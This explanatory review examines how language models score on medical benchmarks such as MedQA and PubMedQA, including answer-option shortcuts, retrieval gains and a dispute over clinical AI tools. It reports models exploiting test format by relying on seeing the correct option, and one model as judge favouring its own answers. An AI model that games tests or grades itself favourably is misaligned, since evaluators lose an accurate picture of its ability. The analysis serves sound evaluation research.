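The best-known test of this kind is in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), by Bedi, Jiang and colleagues. They replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed each question and confirmed that this new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in their original and altered forms, reasoning step by step.

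All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8%, a loss of six questions, and o3-mini fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Bedi acknowledged in *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) that the sample is small and comes from a single exam.

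Cocchieri and colleagues ran a larger test, which was also more informative because it included a version without answer options. They gave 11 models 1,259 MedQA questions in seven forms. The table shows four of these forms for the five large models and two of the six small models.

| Model | Reasoning model | Original | Correct answer moved to D | Correct answer replaced by "none" | No options |
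|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | 94.4% | 94.5% | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 91.8% | 92.0% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 91.4% | 91.2% | 58.1% | 88.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 85.8% | 87.0% | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 83.1% | 84.6% | 41.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 61.4% | 58.3% | 24.1% | 72.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | No | 65.7% | 62.8% | 4.7% | 73.0% |

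Moving the correct answer barely changed the large models' scores. Replacing it with "none" lowered their scores by 19 to 41 points, but removing the options lowered them by only 0 to 4. The small models scored higher without options.

Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, tested three assumptions behind multiple-choice exams: that correct answers come from applying knowledge rather than memorising, that rewording a question doesn't change the answer, and that the candidate can tell when no option is right. They tested eight models on questions from four medical benchmarks, including MedQA, and added a fifth in the paper's final version. For the five large models, they sampled 100 questions per benchmark that all five had answered correctly, so a perfectly consistent model would have stayed at 100%.

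Shuffling the answer options had a marked effect on the three small models but little on the large ones. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the small models had memorised answers. When the researchers turned each question into a true-or-false judgement about the correct option, the small models did better than they had with shuffled options, which suggests that they had much of the knowledge. All eight models had trouble when "None of the above" replaced the correct option. When that choice appeared only in the prompt's instructions, not in the list of options, most models answered correctly less than 40% of the time.

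The order of the answer options seems to matter more when a model is guessing. Gu and colleagues tested models on 175 *New England Journal of Medicine* questions that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the accompanying image. With the image removed, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 20% expected by chance. Reordering the options lowered its score to 32.0%, a loss of ten questions. With the image restored, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 70.9% after reordering. Differences of this size on 175 questions could be partly noise, but all the models lost accuracy when the options were reordered without the image.

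### Turning exam questions into open ones

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, testing 21 models on more than 38,000 questions from exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. They report that the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, dropped by 28.4 points on the English versions of the exams and 31 points on the Polish ones.

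Those figures average the effects of three changes to the questions, none of which was to remove the options. One replaced the correct option with "none". The other two asked the model to pick every correct statement or every correct answer, and gave no credit unless the whole set was right. Five statements allow 31 possible sets, so a lucky guess is much less likely than in a five-option question, and some of the drop would have occurred even if no model had used a shortcut.

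Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% on the questions that Lasik and colleagues made open-ended and 75.1% on the complete, unmodified exams. The two averages cover different questions, so the 12-point gap is only a rough guide to how much the answer options helped.

Scores on open questions also depend heavily on how the answers are marked. Lasik and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of medical experts on 743 answers from four models. The experts accepted 220 answers and the judge 270. The judge gave more weight to overlap with the reference answer than the experts did, and it often missed errors elsewhere in the answer.

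Removing the answer options can lower scores much more when marking is stricter. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, compared 15 models with and without options on four medical benchmarks, including MedQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 58.7% with options. Without them, it scored 49.2% when a language model marked the answers, but only 10.9% when answers had to match the official wording exactly. The exact-match score alone would make the options look worth 48 points, but most of that drop comes from correct answers that were worded differently.

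### Shortcuts or an awkward format

A model that reasons may still lose marks when "none" replaces the correct option, although Bedi and colleagues argue that it should keep its score because the clinical reasoning is unchanged. Many MedQA questions ask for the *most* appropriate step, which implies that one of the listed steps is appropriate. If reassurance, the correct answer, is missing, a candidate might reasonably pick the brace as the best of what remains. The clinician's check removes the questions where "none" is wrong, but it can't remove this mismatch between the question and its options.

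The no-options scores are the best evidence on this point. If a model depended on seeing the right answer, removing all the options should lower its score at least as much as replacing the right one with "none". For the large models on MedQA, removing them lowers scores far less. Llama 3.3 70B got 83.1% right without options and 41.7% with "none" as the correct choice. So on at least 41% of the questions, it gave an acceptable answer without options but failed to choose "none" when that answer was missing from the list, which lack of medical knowledge can't explain.

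Models may simply avoid the option "none". When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the MedQA questions and made "none" the correct option every time, GPT-5-mini chose it 3.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.8%, although random guessing would give 25%. The prompt may have increased this avoidance, because it asked the models to recall a dataset that doesn't contain the option. Models can also favour "none", and if it is always correct, a model that always chooses it will get full marks without reading the questions. MediPhi, a small medical model, gained 3.8 points on the changed Polish exams while nearly every other model's score fell sharply. Lasik and colleagues traced this gain to a tendency to choose "none".

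In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) added the option "none" to four-option questions. It was the correct answer a quarter of the time and replaced a wrong option in the rest, so that always choosing it scored no better than guessing. Reasoning models worked out an answer before seeing the options, then reconsidered it after seeing them. Adding "none" still lowered most of these models' accuracy by 10 to 20 points. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none" in 58% of cases when that was correct and in 6% of cases when it wasn't. This is decent evidence that the models relied on seeing the correct answer among the options, although most of the 15 benchmarks weren't medical.

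The marking behind the no-options figures for MedQA was probably lenient. Cocchieri and colleagues had a language model match each free answer to one of the original options, so a vague answer could get credit for the option it most resembled. If nothing matched, a second model decided whether the answer was valid anyway. A medical expert reviewed 200 of the second model's decisions and found about 81% fully correct. Lenient marking may help explain why all six small models scored 7 to 15 points higher without options, though tempting wrong options probably also mislead weak models. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found the same pattern in seven of their 15 models, all of them fairly small.

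Options therefore probably add several points to a strong model's MedQA score, rather than the 20 to 40 that the "none" tests suggest. Those tests still reveal a fault that matters, because a doctor who asks whether to give drug A or drug B needs to hear if both are wrong. But this is a different fault from not knowing the medicine, and scoring rules that discourage models from declining to answer may contribute to it.

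### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, lose less accuracy when the right answer is "none". The two in the JAMA Network Open study lost 9 and 16 points, while the other four models lost 26 to 38. In the larger MedQA test, the four reasoning models lost 19 to 33 points and Llama 3.3 70B lost 41. That test limited how much the reasoning models could think, which may have made their drops larger. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the four, dates from August 2025, and later models may do better.

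Larger models also seem to benefit more from seeing answer options. Raman and colleagues found that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they answered freely, and that the gap was larger still for reasoning models. The gap remained after correcting for lucky guesses. Choosing the option closest to a wrong free answer explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

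These two findings are compatible. A model that reasons at length can test every option, which helps it both to find the one that fits and to recognise when none does. Wen and colleagues saw a related effect in the true-or-false version of their questions, where OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ were much less consistent at confirming a correct answer when they couldn't see the alternatives.

The 20-to-30-point gap is not a reliable estimate for MedQA. Many of Raman and colleagues' questions are mathematical, so a model can try each option in the problem and see which one works. They also marked free answers by fixed rules, which can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. On MedQA, the four reasoning models lost only 2 to 4 points without options, though they might have lost somewhat more under stricter marking.

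### Why a list of options makes retrieval less necessary

Answer options matter for retrieval because they give a model specific candidates to look for. Picking one of four equally likely candidates takes two bits of information, or the answers to two yes-or-no questions, while picking one of a thousand takes about ten bits. The details of the case supply most of that information in either format, but a search can add much less when the list is short.

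In the foot question, a system with a search tool could look up "foot abduction brace", find that it treats clubfoot, rule it out because the boy's heel is normal, and choose reassurance without reading anything about metatarsus adductus. If the options were removed, it would first have to name the condition and then find out how it usually develops. That search is harder, and it is what a doctor with a real patient needs to do. A correct choice therefore shows only that the system found enough evidence to reject the other options, not that it found evidence for its answer.

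The early MedQA baseline that chose the option with the highest search score used the answer options in much the same way. Researchers can prevent this by hiding the options from the search step.

The amount of evidence needed to answer a question also depends on how plausible its wrong options are. When Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options in their image questions with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy with the image rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. The model and images were the same, but a vague idea of the answer was now enough. In one of their tests, Wen and colleagues lengthened the list to 26 options, also by adding options from other questions. This probably helps to explain why the large models mostly coped with the longer list.

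Answer options that are easy to eliminate also leave less room for retrieval to improve the score. If a model can answer 80% of open questions from memory, a perfect search tool could add 20 points. If elimination has already raised the model's score to 90%, the same tool can add only 10 points and will look half as useful.

PubMedQA is different because its choices are always yes, no and maybe, which give no clue to any particular question. The standard test also supplies the abstract, so there is no search for the choices to shorten. Cocchieri and colleagues left PubMedQA out because such questions can't be made open-ended in the same way. The fixed choices still make guessing easy, and answering "yes" every time gets the same score on the standard test as on PubMedQA*, the version without the abstract.

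## How much retrieval changes the scores

The most direct test of whether retrieval helps is to run the same model on the same questions with and without it. The difference in accuracy is the retrieval lift. On MedQA, published lifts are mostly small and some are negative. On PubMedQA*, a version of PubMedQA with the abstract removed, they can exceed 30 points. The lift alone is a poor measure of search quality, because it also depends on how many questions the model could already answer.

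### How closed-book accuracy limits the lift

Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly without documents. Retrieval corrects a share f of its wrong answers. It also spoils a share b of its right ones, for instance by putting a misleading passage in front of a model that would otherwise have been correct. With retrieval, the model therefore gets p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f of the questions right. Subtracting p gives

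lift = (1 − p)f − pb

A fairly good retrieval system might correct half of a model's wrong answers (f = 0.5) and make 2% of its right answers wrong (b = 0.02). How much this raises the score depends heavily on the model.

| Closed-book accuracy (p) | Points gained from corrected answers | Points lost from spoiled answers | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37.5 | 0.5 | +37.0 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 1.0 | +24.0 |
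| 75% | 12.5 | 1.5 | +11.0 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 1.9 | +0.6 |
| 98% | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

This system adds 37 points to the score of a model guessing among four options, but only 0.6 points to that of a model already at 95%. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions, the smaller gain comes from correcting about 32 wrong answers and making 24 right ones wrong, a net gain of eight. The standard error of a 95% score on that many questions, or how far chance typically moves it, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,273), also about 0.6 points. Comparing the two runs question by question barely reduces this error. A 0.6-point gain would reach two standard errors only on a test of nearly 5,000 questions, about four times the size of MedQA's.

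With these values of f and b, the lift is zero when closed-book accuracy is f / (f + b), or 96.2%, and negative when accuracy is higher. The best closed-book scores on MedQA questions are already around 96%.

Both f and b vary with the model. A strong model probably has a lower f, because the questions it gets wrong tend to be hard. It may also have a lower b, if it is better at dismissing misleading passages. The table therefore illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a forecast for any particular system.

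Mistakes in MedQA's answer key would further limit how much retrieval can raise the score. If 2% of the official answers were wrong, and these accounted for two of the five points lost by a model scoring 95%, retrieval could correct only the other three. It would then add 1.5 points and remove 1.9, leaving the score 0.4 points lower. On a question with a wrong official answer, good evidence can even lower the score by leading the model to the true answer.

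A low closed-book score leaves room for retrieval to produce a large gain but doesn't guarantee one. When Liévin and colleagues gave InstructGPT passages from Wikipedia, its MedQA score rose by only 1.3 points, although more than half of its answers had been wrong. If the passages turned 2% of its right answers wrong, they corrected only about 4% of its wrong ones. In that case, the problem was mainly the search or the model's use of the results. For a model that already scores 95% without retrieval, a small gain may only mean that there was little left to correct.

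### GPT-4 on five question sets

The best-known test of retrieval on medical questions is *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024), though the models it tested are now old. It combined five existing question sets into MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 questions. Three of the sets come from exams: MedQA's US questions, MedMCQA, and the medical parts of MMLU. The other two, PubMedQA* and BioASQ-Y/N, concern the research literature. BioASQ-Y/N consists of yes-or-no questions from biomedical experts, with answers that can be found in PubMed.

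The team also built a retrieval toolkit, MedRAG, which searched PubMed abstracts, Wikipedia, the 18 textbooks released with MedQA, and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. Four search methods each ranked the passages, and the toolkit merged the rankings and put the top 32 passages in the model's prompt. In the comparison runs, the models reasoned step by step without any documents.

The search step received only the question, not the answer options, because people with a real medical question have no list of options. The model still saw the options when it answered.

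| Question set | Questions | GPT-4 without retrieval | GPT-4 with retrieval | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (medical) | 1,089 | 89.44% | 87.24% | −2.20 |
| MedQA (US) | 1,273 | 83.97% | 82.80% | −1.17 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 69.88% | 66.65% | −3.23 |
| PubMedQA* | 500 | 39.60% | 70.60% | +31.00 |
| BioASQ-Y/N | 618 | 84.30% | 92.56% | +8.26 |
| Average of the five | | 73.44% | 79.97% | +6.53 |

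With retrieval, GPT-4's average score rose by 6.5 points, all of it from the two literature sets. Its scores on the three exam sets fell by an average of 2.2 points. The overall average weights each set equally, although MedMCQA has more than eight times as many questions as PubMedQA*. If each question is weighted equally instead, the gain shrinks to 0.4 points.

The other five models also did better with retrieval on both literature sets, though one gained only 0.2 points on PubMedQA*. On MedQA, GPT-3.5 gained 1.6 points and the other four lost between 1.8 and 4.1. Later papers often cite MIRAGE for an improvement of "up to 18%". That figure is GPT-3.5's relative gain. Its average rose 10.9 points, from 60.69% to 71.57%, and most of that rise also came from the literature sets.

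GPT-4's drop of 1.2 points on MedQA is small enough to be due to chance, and it reveals little about how often retrieval helped or hurt. At a closed-book accuracy of 84%, a system that corrects 19% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones produces roughly this result, but so does one that corrects 45% and spoils 10%. The second system finds useful evidence far more often but also spoils twice as many right answers. Researchers would need to publish the number of answers that changed in each direction to distinguish the two, and they could do so without running more experiments.

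Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with 30 combinations of document collection and search method. The combination made little difference on MedQA, where scores all fell between 63.5% and 67.5%, compared with 65.0% without retrieval. On PubMedQA*, scores depended mostly on the collection. GPT-3.5 scored between 55% and 69% when the collection included PubMed, and between 22% and 31% when it didn't, which was worse than the 36.0% it scored without retrieval.

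The number of passages also affected the two kinds of benchmark differently. On the exam sets, GPT-3.5 often did worse with a few passages than with none, then improved as the number rose to 32. On PubMedQA*, one passage was enough for a high score, and adding more lowered it. A PubMedQA* question has a single source passage, while an exam question usually requires a system to gather facts from several places.

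### Why PubMedQA* is an easy search

Removing the abstract from PubMedQA gives the model a reason to search, but the search is unusually easy because each question is the title of the article that answers it. Looking for one particular document is called a known-item search. PubMed holds many relevant studies on statins before bypass surgery, but only one has the PubMedQA question as its title, and a system that matches words will tend to rank it first. MedRAG ranked the source abstract first for 79.6% of the PubMedQA* questions. Retrieval with BM25 alone, a word-matching formula that often failed on MedQA's long patient cases, raised GPT-3.5's PubMedQA* score from 36.0% to 66.2%.

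A doctor with a question about statins doesn't start with the title of the right paper, and has to choose search terms and weigh studies that disagree. PubMedQA* tests very little of this. A PubMed record also normally includes the abstract's conclusion, which the standard version of the test removes, so a successful search can give the model a sentence that states the answer.

The 31-point gain also looks large partly because GPT-4 started so low. Without the abstract, it scored 39.6%, well below the 55.2% a model would get by always answering "yes". With retrieval, it scored 70.6%, about 15 points above that.

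A closed-book score this low suggests that GPT-4 remembered little about the individual papers, or at least couldn't connect what it remembered to their titles. On MedQA, by contrast, the same model scored 84% from memory. But the PubMedQA* score probably understates what the model knew about the topics, because the labels follow single studies and a sensible "maybe" often counts as wrong.

For the same reason, a higher closed-book score on PubMedQA* doesn't necessarily mean better recall. PMC-LLaMA, a small medical model, got 55.8% without documents, far ahead of GPT-4, but answering "yes" every time would get only three fewer questions right. The model was also much weaker than GPT-4 on the other four sets. A tendency to say "yes" explains its PubMedQA* score at least as well as the medical training that Xiong and colleagues credit.

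BioASQ-Y/N is a somewhat better test of search because its questions aren't article titles. GPT-4 answered 84.3% of them correctly without documents, and retrieval added 8.3 of the remaining 15.7 points. This is much smaller than the 31-point gain, but the search was harder and GPT-4 had less room to improve.

Newer results on PubMedQA* remain in the same range. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the MIRAGE sets to test BRIDGE, a method that trains a language model and its search component together. The small open model they used, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 66.6% on PubMedQA* with ordinary retrieval, 69.8% with MedRAG and 68.8% with BRIDGE. Its best score was within a point of GPT-4's 2024 result, which would be expected if the task is mostly to find the abstract and read off its finding.

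The same experiment shows why the baseline in a retrieval study needs checking. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.2% on PubMedQA* without retrieval, which would imply that retrieval added more than 40 points. But it also scored 0.71% on MedQA, where guessing gets about 25%, so lack of knowledge can't explain a score that low. Xiao and colleagues used the base version, which isn't trained to follow instructions, and it probably failed to give answers in a form the scoring program could read. Adding retrieval also changed the prompt, so some of the apparent gain may come from better formatting.

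### Two recent studies that seem to disagree

In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test and concluded that retrieval adds little. They tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten medical question sets. The models read the top five documents from one of four collections: PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and HealthCareMagic, a site where doctors answer patients' questions. The team used four search methods and compared every combination with the same model answering without documents.

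The paper reports that retrieval usually changes the result by no more than one or two points. Seven of the sets have open-ended answers, scored mainly with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. The largest average gain for any model across those seven sets was 1.18 points on a 100-point scale. Only BioASQ showed clear gains, with PubMed abstracts raising Llama 3.1 8B's score from 21.65 to 27.43. As in MIRAGE, retrieval helped most when the questions came from the literature that the system searched.

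ROUGE-L is a poor guide to medical accuracy because it scores an answer by how closely its wording matches a reference answer, whether or not the answer is correct. All the models averaged between 12 and 15 on ROUGE-L, with or without retrieval, but retrieval could easily have improved the content of the answers without the scores showing it.

The multiple-choice results would be more useful, but some are hard to believe. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.8% on MedQA without retrieval. Thapa and colleagues got between 52% and 71% from the same model, depending on the type of question and whether it reasoned first. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists 63.5% for the newer Qwen3-8B and 72.6% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which has extra medical training. In the Nourbakhsh results, the 7-billion-parameter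 Qwen2.5 also beats the 72-billion one on MedQA, by 83.7% to 81.9%, and Llama 3.1 70B scores 89.1% without retrieval, 81.1% with medical textbooks and 91.7% with Yahoo Answers. Yahoo Answers is very unlikely to be ten points more useful than textbooks in a medical exam. A fault in the prompts or in the way the program extracted answers seems more likely.

These oddities cast more doubt on the exact size of the effect than on its direction. Averaged over MedQA, MedMCQA and MMLU, accuracy fell in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection. The largest fall, 7.1 points for Mistral-7B with PubMed abstracts, is well outside the one-to-two-point range in the paper's summary. But if the baselines are too high, the losses are probably exaggerated, because the formula makes a high baseline hard to improve on and easy to fall below.

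A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids the high baselines. The team chose 100 PubMedQA questions for which every search method had found enough information to answer, according to a language model judge. Without documents, the five models scored between 38% and 46%. With documents found by BM25, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 41% to 66% and Llama 3.1 8B from 41% to 58%, but both Qwen models got slightly worse. When the researchers mixed in 20 unrelated documents, every model scored lower than it had without documents, between 23% and 35%.

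Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is the model's weak use of evidence. Their experiment supports this for some of their models, but it isn't a general result. Researchers have since studied directly how models ignore or over-trust what they read. In MIRAGE, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read 32 passages, at most a few of which could have been the source abstract, and still scored about 70% on PubMedQA*. The other passages were at least on related topics, but the stronger models could clearly pick out the relevant one most of the time. The newer experiment also used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points between its models aren't reliable.

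Chen and colleagues report a substantial gain on MedQA. Their system, MedVRAG, searches about 350,000 pages from biomedical articles, each stored as an image to keep tables and diagrams intact. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can read images, processes the ten top-ranked pages. It then either answers the question or writes a new search query. This can continue for up to three rounds, with notes carried from one round to the next.

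The team added the components one at a time, which shows roughly how much each contributes to the MedQA score.

| System | MedQA score |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.4% |
| One search over extracted text | 74.8% |
| One search over page images | 75.8% |
| Up to three rounds of search | 77.6% |
| Three rounds with notes | 79.4% |

The total gain of 8 points, or about 100 questions, is far too large to be chance, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. They acknowledge that the individual steps of one or two points are much less certain.

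In one of their examples, a woman with lupus starts taking hydroxychloroquine, and the question asks which side effect is most important to monitor. The first search returned pages about the drug's uses and doses. The model then searched for retinal damage and screening guidelines, found a monitoring schedule, and answered correctly. The MedQA team's retriever couldn't make this kind of second search in 2020. However, the model's query already contained the right answer, "retinal toxicity", so its parametric knowledge evidently guided the search, which then confirmed the answer.

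Some of the 8 points may not come from the documents. The reading model receives the answer options before it writes a new query, so it can search for the options themselves, which MIRAGE's rules don't allow. It also gets up to three attempts at a question, while the version without retrieval gets one. No version had three attempts without documents.

The two studies' results can be reconciled. MedVRAG's model started at 71.4%, which left plenty of room for improvement, and its retrieval system was much more elaborate than a single search that returns five documents. If the system made 2% of the model's right answers wrong, it corrected about 33% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would lower the score of a model that starts at 95% by about a quarter of a point. MedQA scores would therefore make the system look valuable with the first model and useless with the second, even if it found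 evidence equally well for both.

The studies differ on what limits retrieval. Chen and colleagues sorted MedVRAG's remaining MedQA errors by cause. In 36% of them, no relevant page had reached the top 100, and in another 20%, a filtering step had discarded a relevant page. The model misread the right page in 30% of cases, and a new query drifted off topic in the remaining 15%. One person did the sorting, so these shares are rough, but they suggest that missing evidence caused more of this system's errors than misread evidence did.

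MedVRAG's PubMedQA scores shouldn't be compared with those in MIRAGE. Chen and colleagues say they follow the MIRAGE split, and they report 73.7% for their model without retrieval and 77.2% for the full system. A closed-book score of 73.7% would be far above GPT-4's 39.6%. It is close to what models usually score when the prompt includes the abstract, so the test was probably the standard one, which supplies it. If so, the 3.5-point gain measures how much other articles help when the model already has the one that answers the question. Retrieval results on PubMedQA are hard to interpret unless the paper says whether the prompt included the abstract.

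### General models against clinical search tools

In 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether general-purpose models are better than AI tools built for doctors, which is a different question from whether memory is better than retrieval. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two commercial assistants that answer doctors' questions from medical sources. A revised version, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 500 MedQA questions, 500 prompts from HealthBench (OpenAI's collection of health conversations) and 100 questions that clinicians had asked during their work.

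The general models scored highest on all three. On MedQA, Gemini got 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a summary by iatroX, which sells a competing tool. Twelve doctors rated the answers to the clinicians' questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The general models averaged between 3.52 and 3.62, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. OpenEvidence trailed the general models most on clarity. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, while the general models declined between 1% and 3%.

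Every system in the comparison could retrieve documents. The journal's *Peer Review File* quotes the methods: "Search tools were enabled for all runs." Because no system was also run with search switched off, the study provides no retrieval lift for any of them and does not show that a good memory beats a good search engine.

The MedQA part probably depended very little on search. Gemini 3.1 Pro got over 98% on the German medical exams in Cirkel and colleagues' closed-book test, so it could very likely have answered nearly all of the MedQA questions without looking anything up. OpenEvidence's lower score might be due to an older or smaller underlying model, retrieved passages that led it away from correct answers, or instructions that suit doctors' questions better than exams. Its design isn't public, and we can't tell from the score which explanation is right.

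The reviewers had objected strongly to the first version, which didn't yet include the clinicians' questions. One pointed out that OpenAI had created HealthBench, an OpenAI model did the grading, and another OpenAI model came first. The reviewer also noted that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the newest models may have trained on them. The researchers had typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but queried the general models through APIs, and hidden instructions or length limits on the websites could have affected the answers. The reviewer also thought that two clinical tools and three general models were too few to support claims about whole categories.

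Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the clinicians' questions, which had never been public, and the blinded ratings. They replaced the single grader for HealthBench with a vote among three models from different companies, and dropped the statistical comparison of the two categories. They said they had to use the websites because the clinical tools offered no public programming interface. In the second round, the reviewer still objected to using the competing models as judges and argued that the doctors' ratings should be the main evidence. The reviewer also noted that the study didn't compare the quality of the systems' citations, which is a serious omission for anyone interested in retrieval.

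These changes made the study considerably better. The ratings of unpublished questions are the strongest part, because contamination can't explain them and no AI company controlled them. But the questions came from clinicians using a version of GPT at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, so they may resemble what people tend to ask a general chatbot. The raters also agreed only weakly on individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The ranking is more solid than this suggests, because each system received 300 ratings and all 12 doctors preferred the general models overall.

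According to iatroX, OpenEvidence publicly alleged that the study involved contamination, misrepresented metrics and an undisclosed conflict of interest. A preprint with the opposite result followed within weeks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers to 620 questions that doctors had submitted to OpenEvidence, with the makers' names hidden. Each doctor judged questions from their own specialty. The general models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, again with web search on.

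OpenEvidence came first on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost, with ties counting as neither. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence scored +38.8 on quality of sources. Its lead in accuracy was smaller but still clear among doctors without an OpenEvidence account (+22.6) and on questions from HealthBench (+14.1).

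OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. The researchers are not affiliated with the company, fixed their analysis in advance, and have published the questions, answers and ratings so others can check the work. But only 149 of the 12,000 doctors whom OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey, and those who did may not be typical. The questions also came from people who had already chosen to ask OpenEvidence, which is the opposite of the problem with the NYU questions.

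The result for source quality is weaker than it looks because, in the main analysis, the doctors judged which answer had more authoritative sources without seeing the citations. They could go by guidelines or trials mentioned in the text, but they couldn't check whether those sources existed or supported the claims. Among the third of doctors who did see citations, OpenEvidence's lead on source quality was larger, at +59.3. The researchers treated these ratings as secondary because citation style might reveal which system had written an answer.

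Doctors also tended to rate longer answers as more accurate and more complete. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter of the two in 83% of its comparisons, which may explain much of its poor showing. Length doesn't explain OpenEvidence's win, because its answers were about as long as Claude's and Gemini's, and it won on accuracy even when its answer was the shorter one.

Feng and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because they used different questions, raters and rating methods. How each team got OpenEvidence's answers may also matter. Feng's team used a programming interface, partly to avoid the formatting problems of copying text from the website. Vishwanath's team used the website, and OpenEvidence did worst on clarity in their study. Nobody has shown that copying caused the low clarity ratings, but a simple test would be to rate the same answers with and without the formatting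 problems.

The preprint also gives some support to the reviewer who distrusted AI judges. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the doctors' comparisons. The models usually agreed with the doctors about which system was best, but they often ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers. Combining the three judges didn't solve the problem. HealthBench graders follow a list of criteria instead of choosing between two answers, so the finding doesn't carry over directly, but it is a reason to give the HealthBench part of the earlier study less weight than the doctors' ratings.

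Even with perfect raters, neither study would show how much retrieval contributed. The questions in Feng and colleagues' sample vary widely in how much they depend on it. One asks what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, a standard definition that a model can recall. Another asks what percentage of patients in OPRA, a rectal cancer trial, had a particular stage of disease, and few models are likely to answer that reliably without finding the paper. The published comparisons combine both kinds of question in one score for each system. Every system also had search available throughout, so OpenEvidence may have won because it found better sources or because it wrote answers that doctors liked more. Separating these explanations would require at least a run with search switched off.

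## What a high score hides: false, outdated and unsupported answers

In *From Small to Large* (2026), the strongest of 14 current models scored 94.7% on MedQA, compared with 87.0% for experts. It scored 81.6% on PubMedQA, compared with 78.0% for experts, though that lead is within the margin of error. The model still got about one MedQA question in 19 wrong, and its score doesn't show whether it gave those answers as confidently as its correct ones or said that it was unsure.

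Some of the errors that matter most in practice can't appear in the score. A model may repeat advice that newer research has overturned, or add an invented detail to a correct answer. Researchers call such an invented detail a hallucination, meaning a fluent statement that is false or that the cited source does not support.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Both benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. A model that abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying that the evidence is insufficient, therefore scores 0. A blind guess among MedQA's four options scores 0.25 on average, so answering raises a model's average score however little it knows.

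An examiner can change this by deducting k points for each wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than k / (1 + k).

If a wrong answer loses k = 1/3 of a point, answering beats abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 25%. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 1/3 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. A model that can rule out one option has a one-in-three chance of being right and gains an average of 1/9 of a point by answering. This penalty therefore removes the reward for blind guessing but still favours an educated guess. With k = 3, the threshold rises to 75%. A blind guess then loses two points on average, and a guess between two remaining options loses one.

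Suppose two models each know the answer to 90% of MedQA's questions. One abstains on the rest and the other guesses blindly.

| Points deducted for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the usual scoring) | 90% | 92.5% |
| 1/3 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 90% | 70% |

On the 1,273 test questions, the guessing model gives about 95 wrong answers that the other model avoids, but the usual scoring puts the guessing model 2.5 points ahead.

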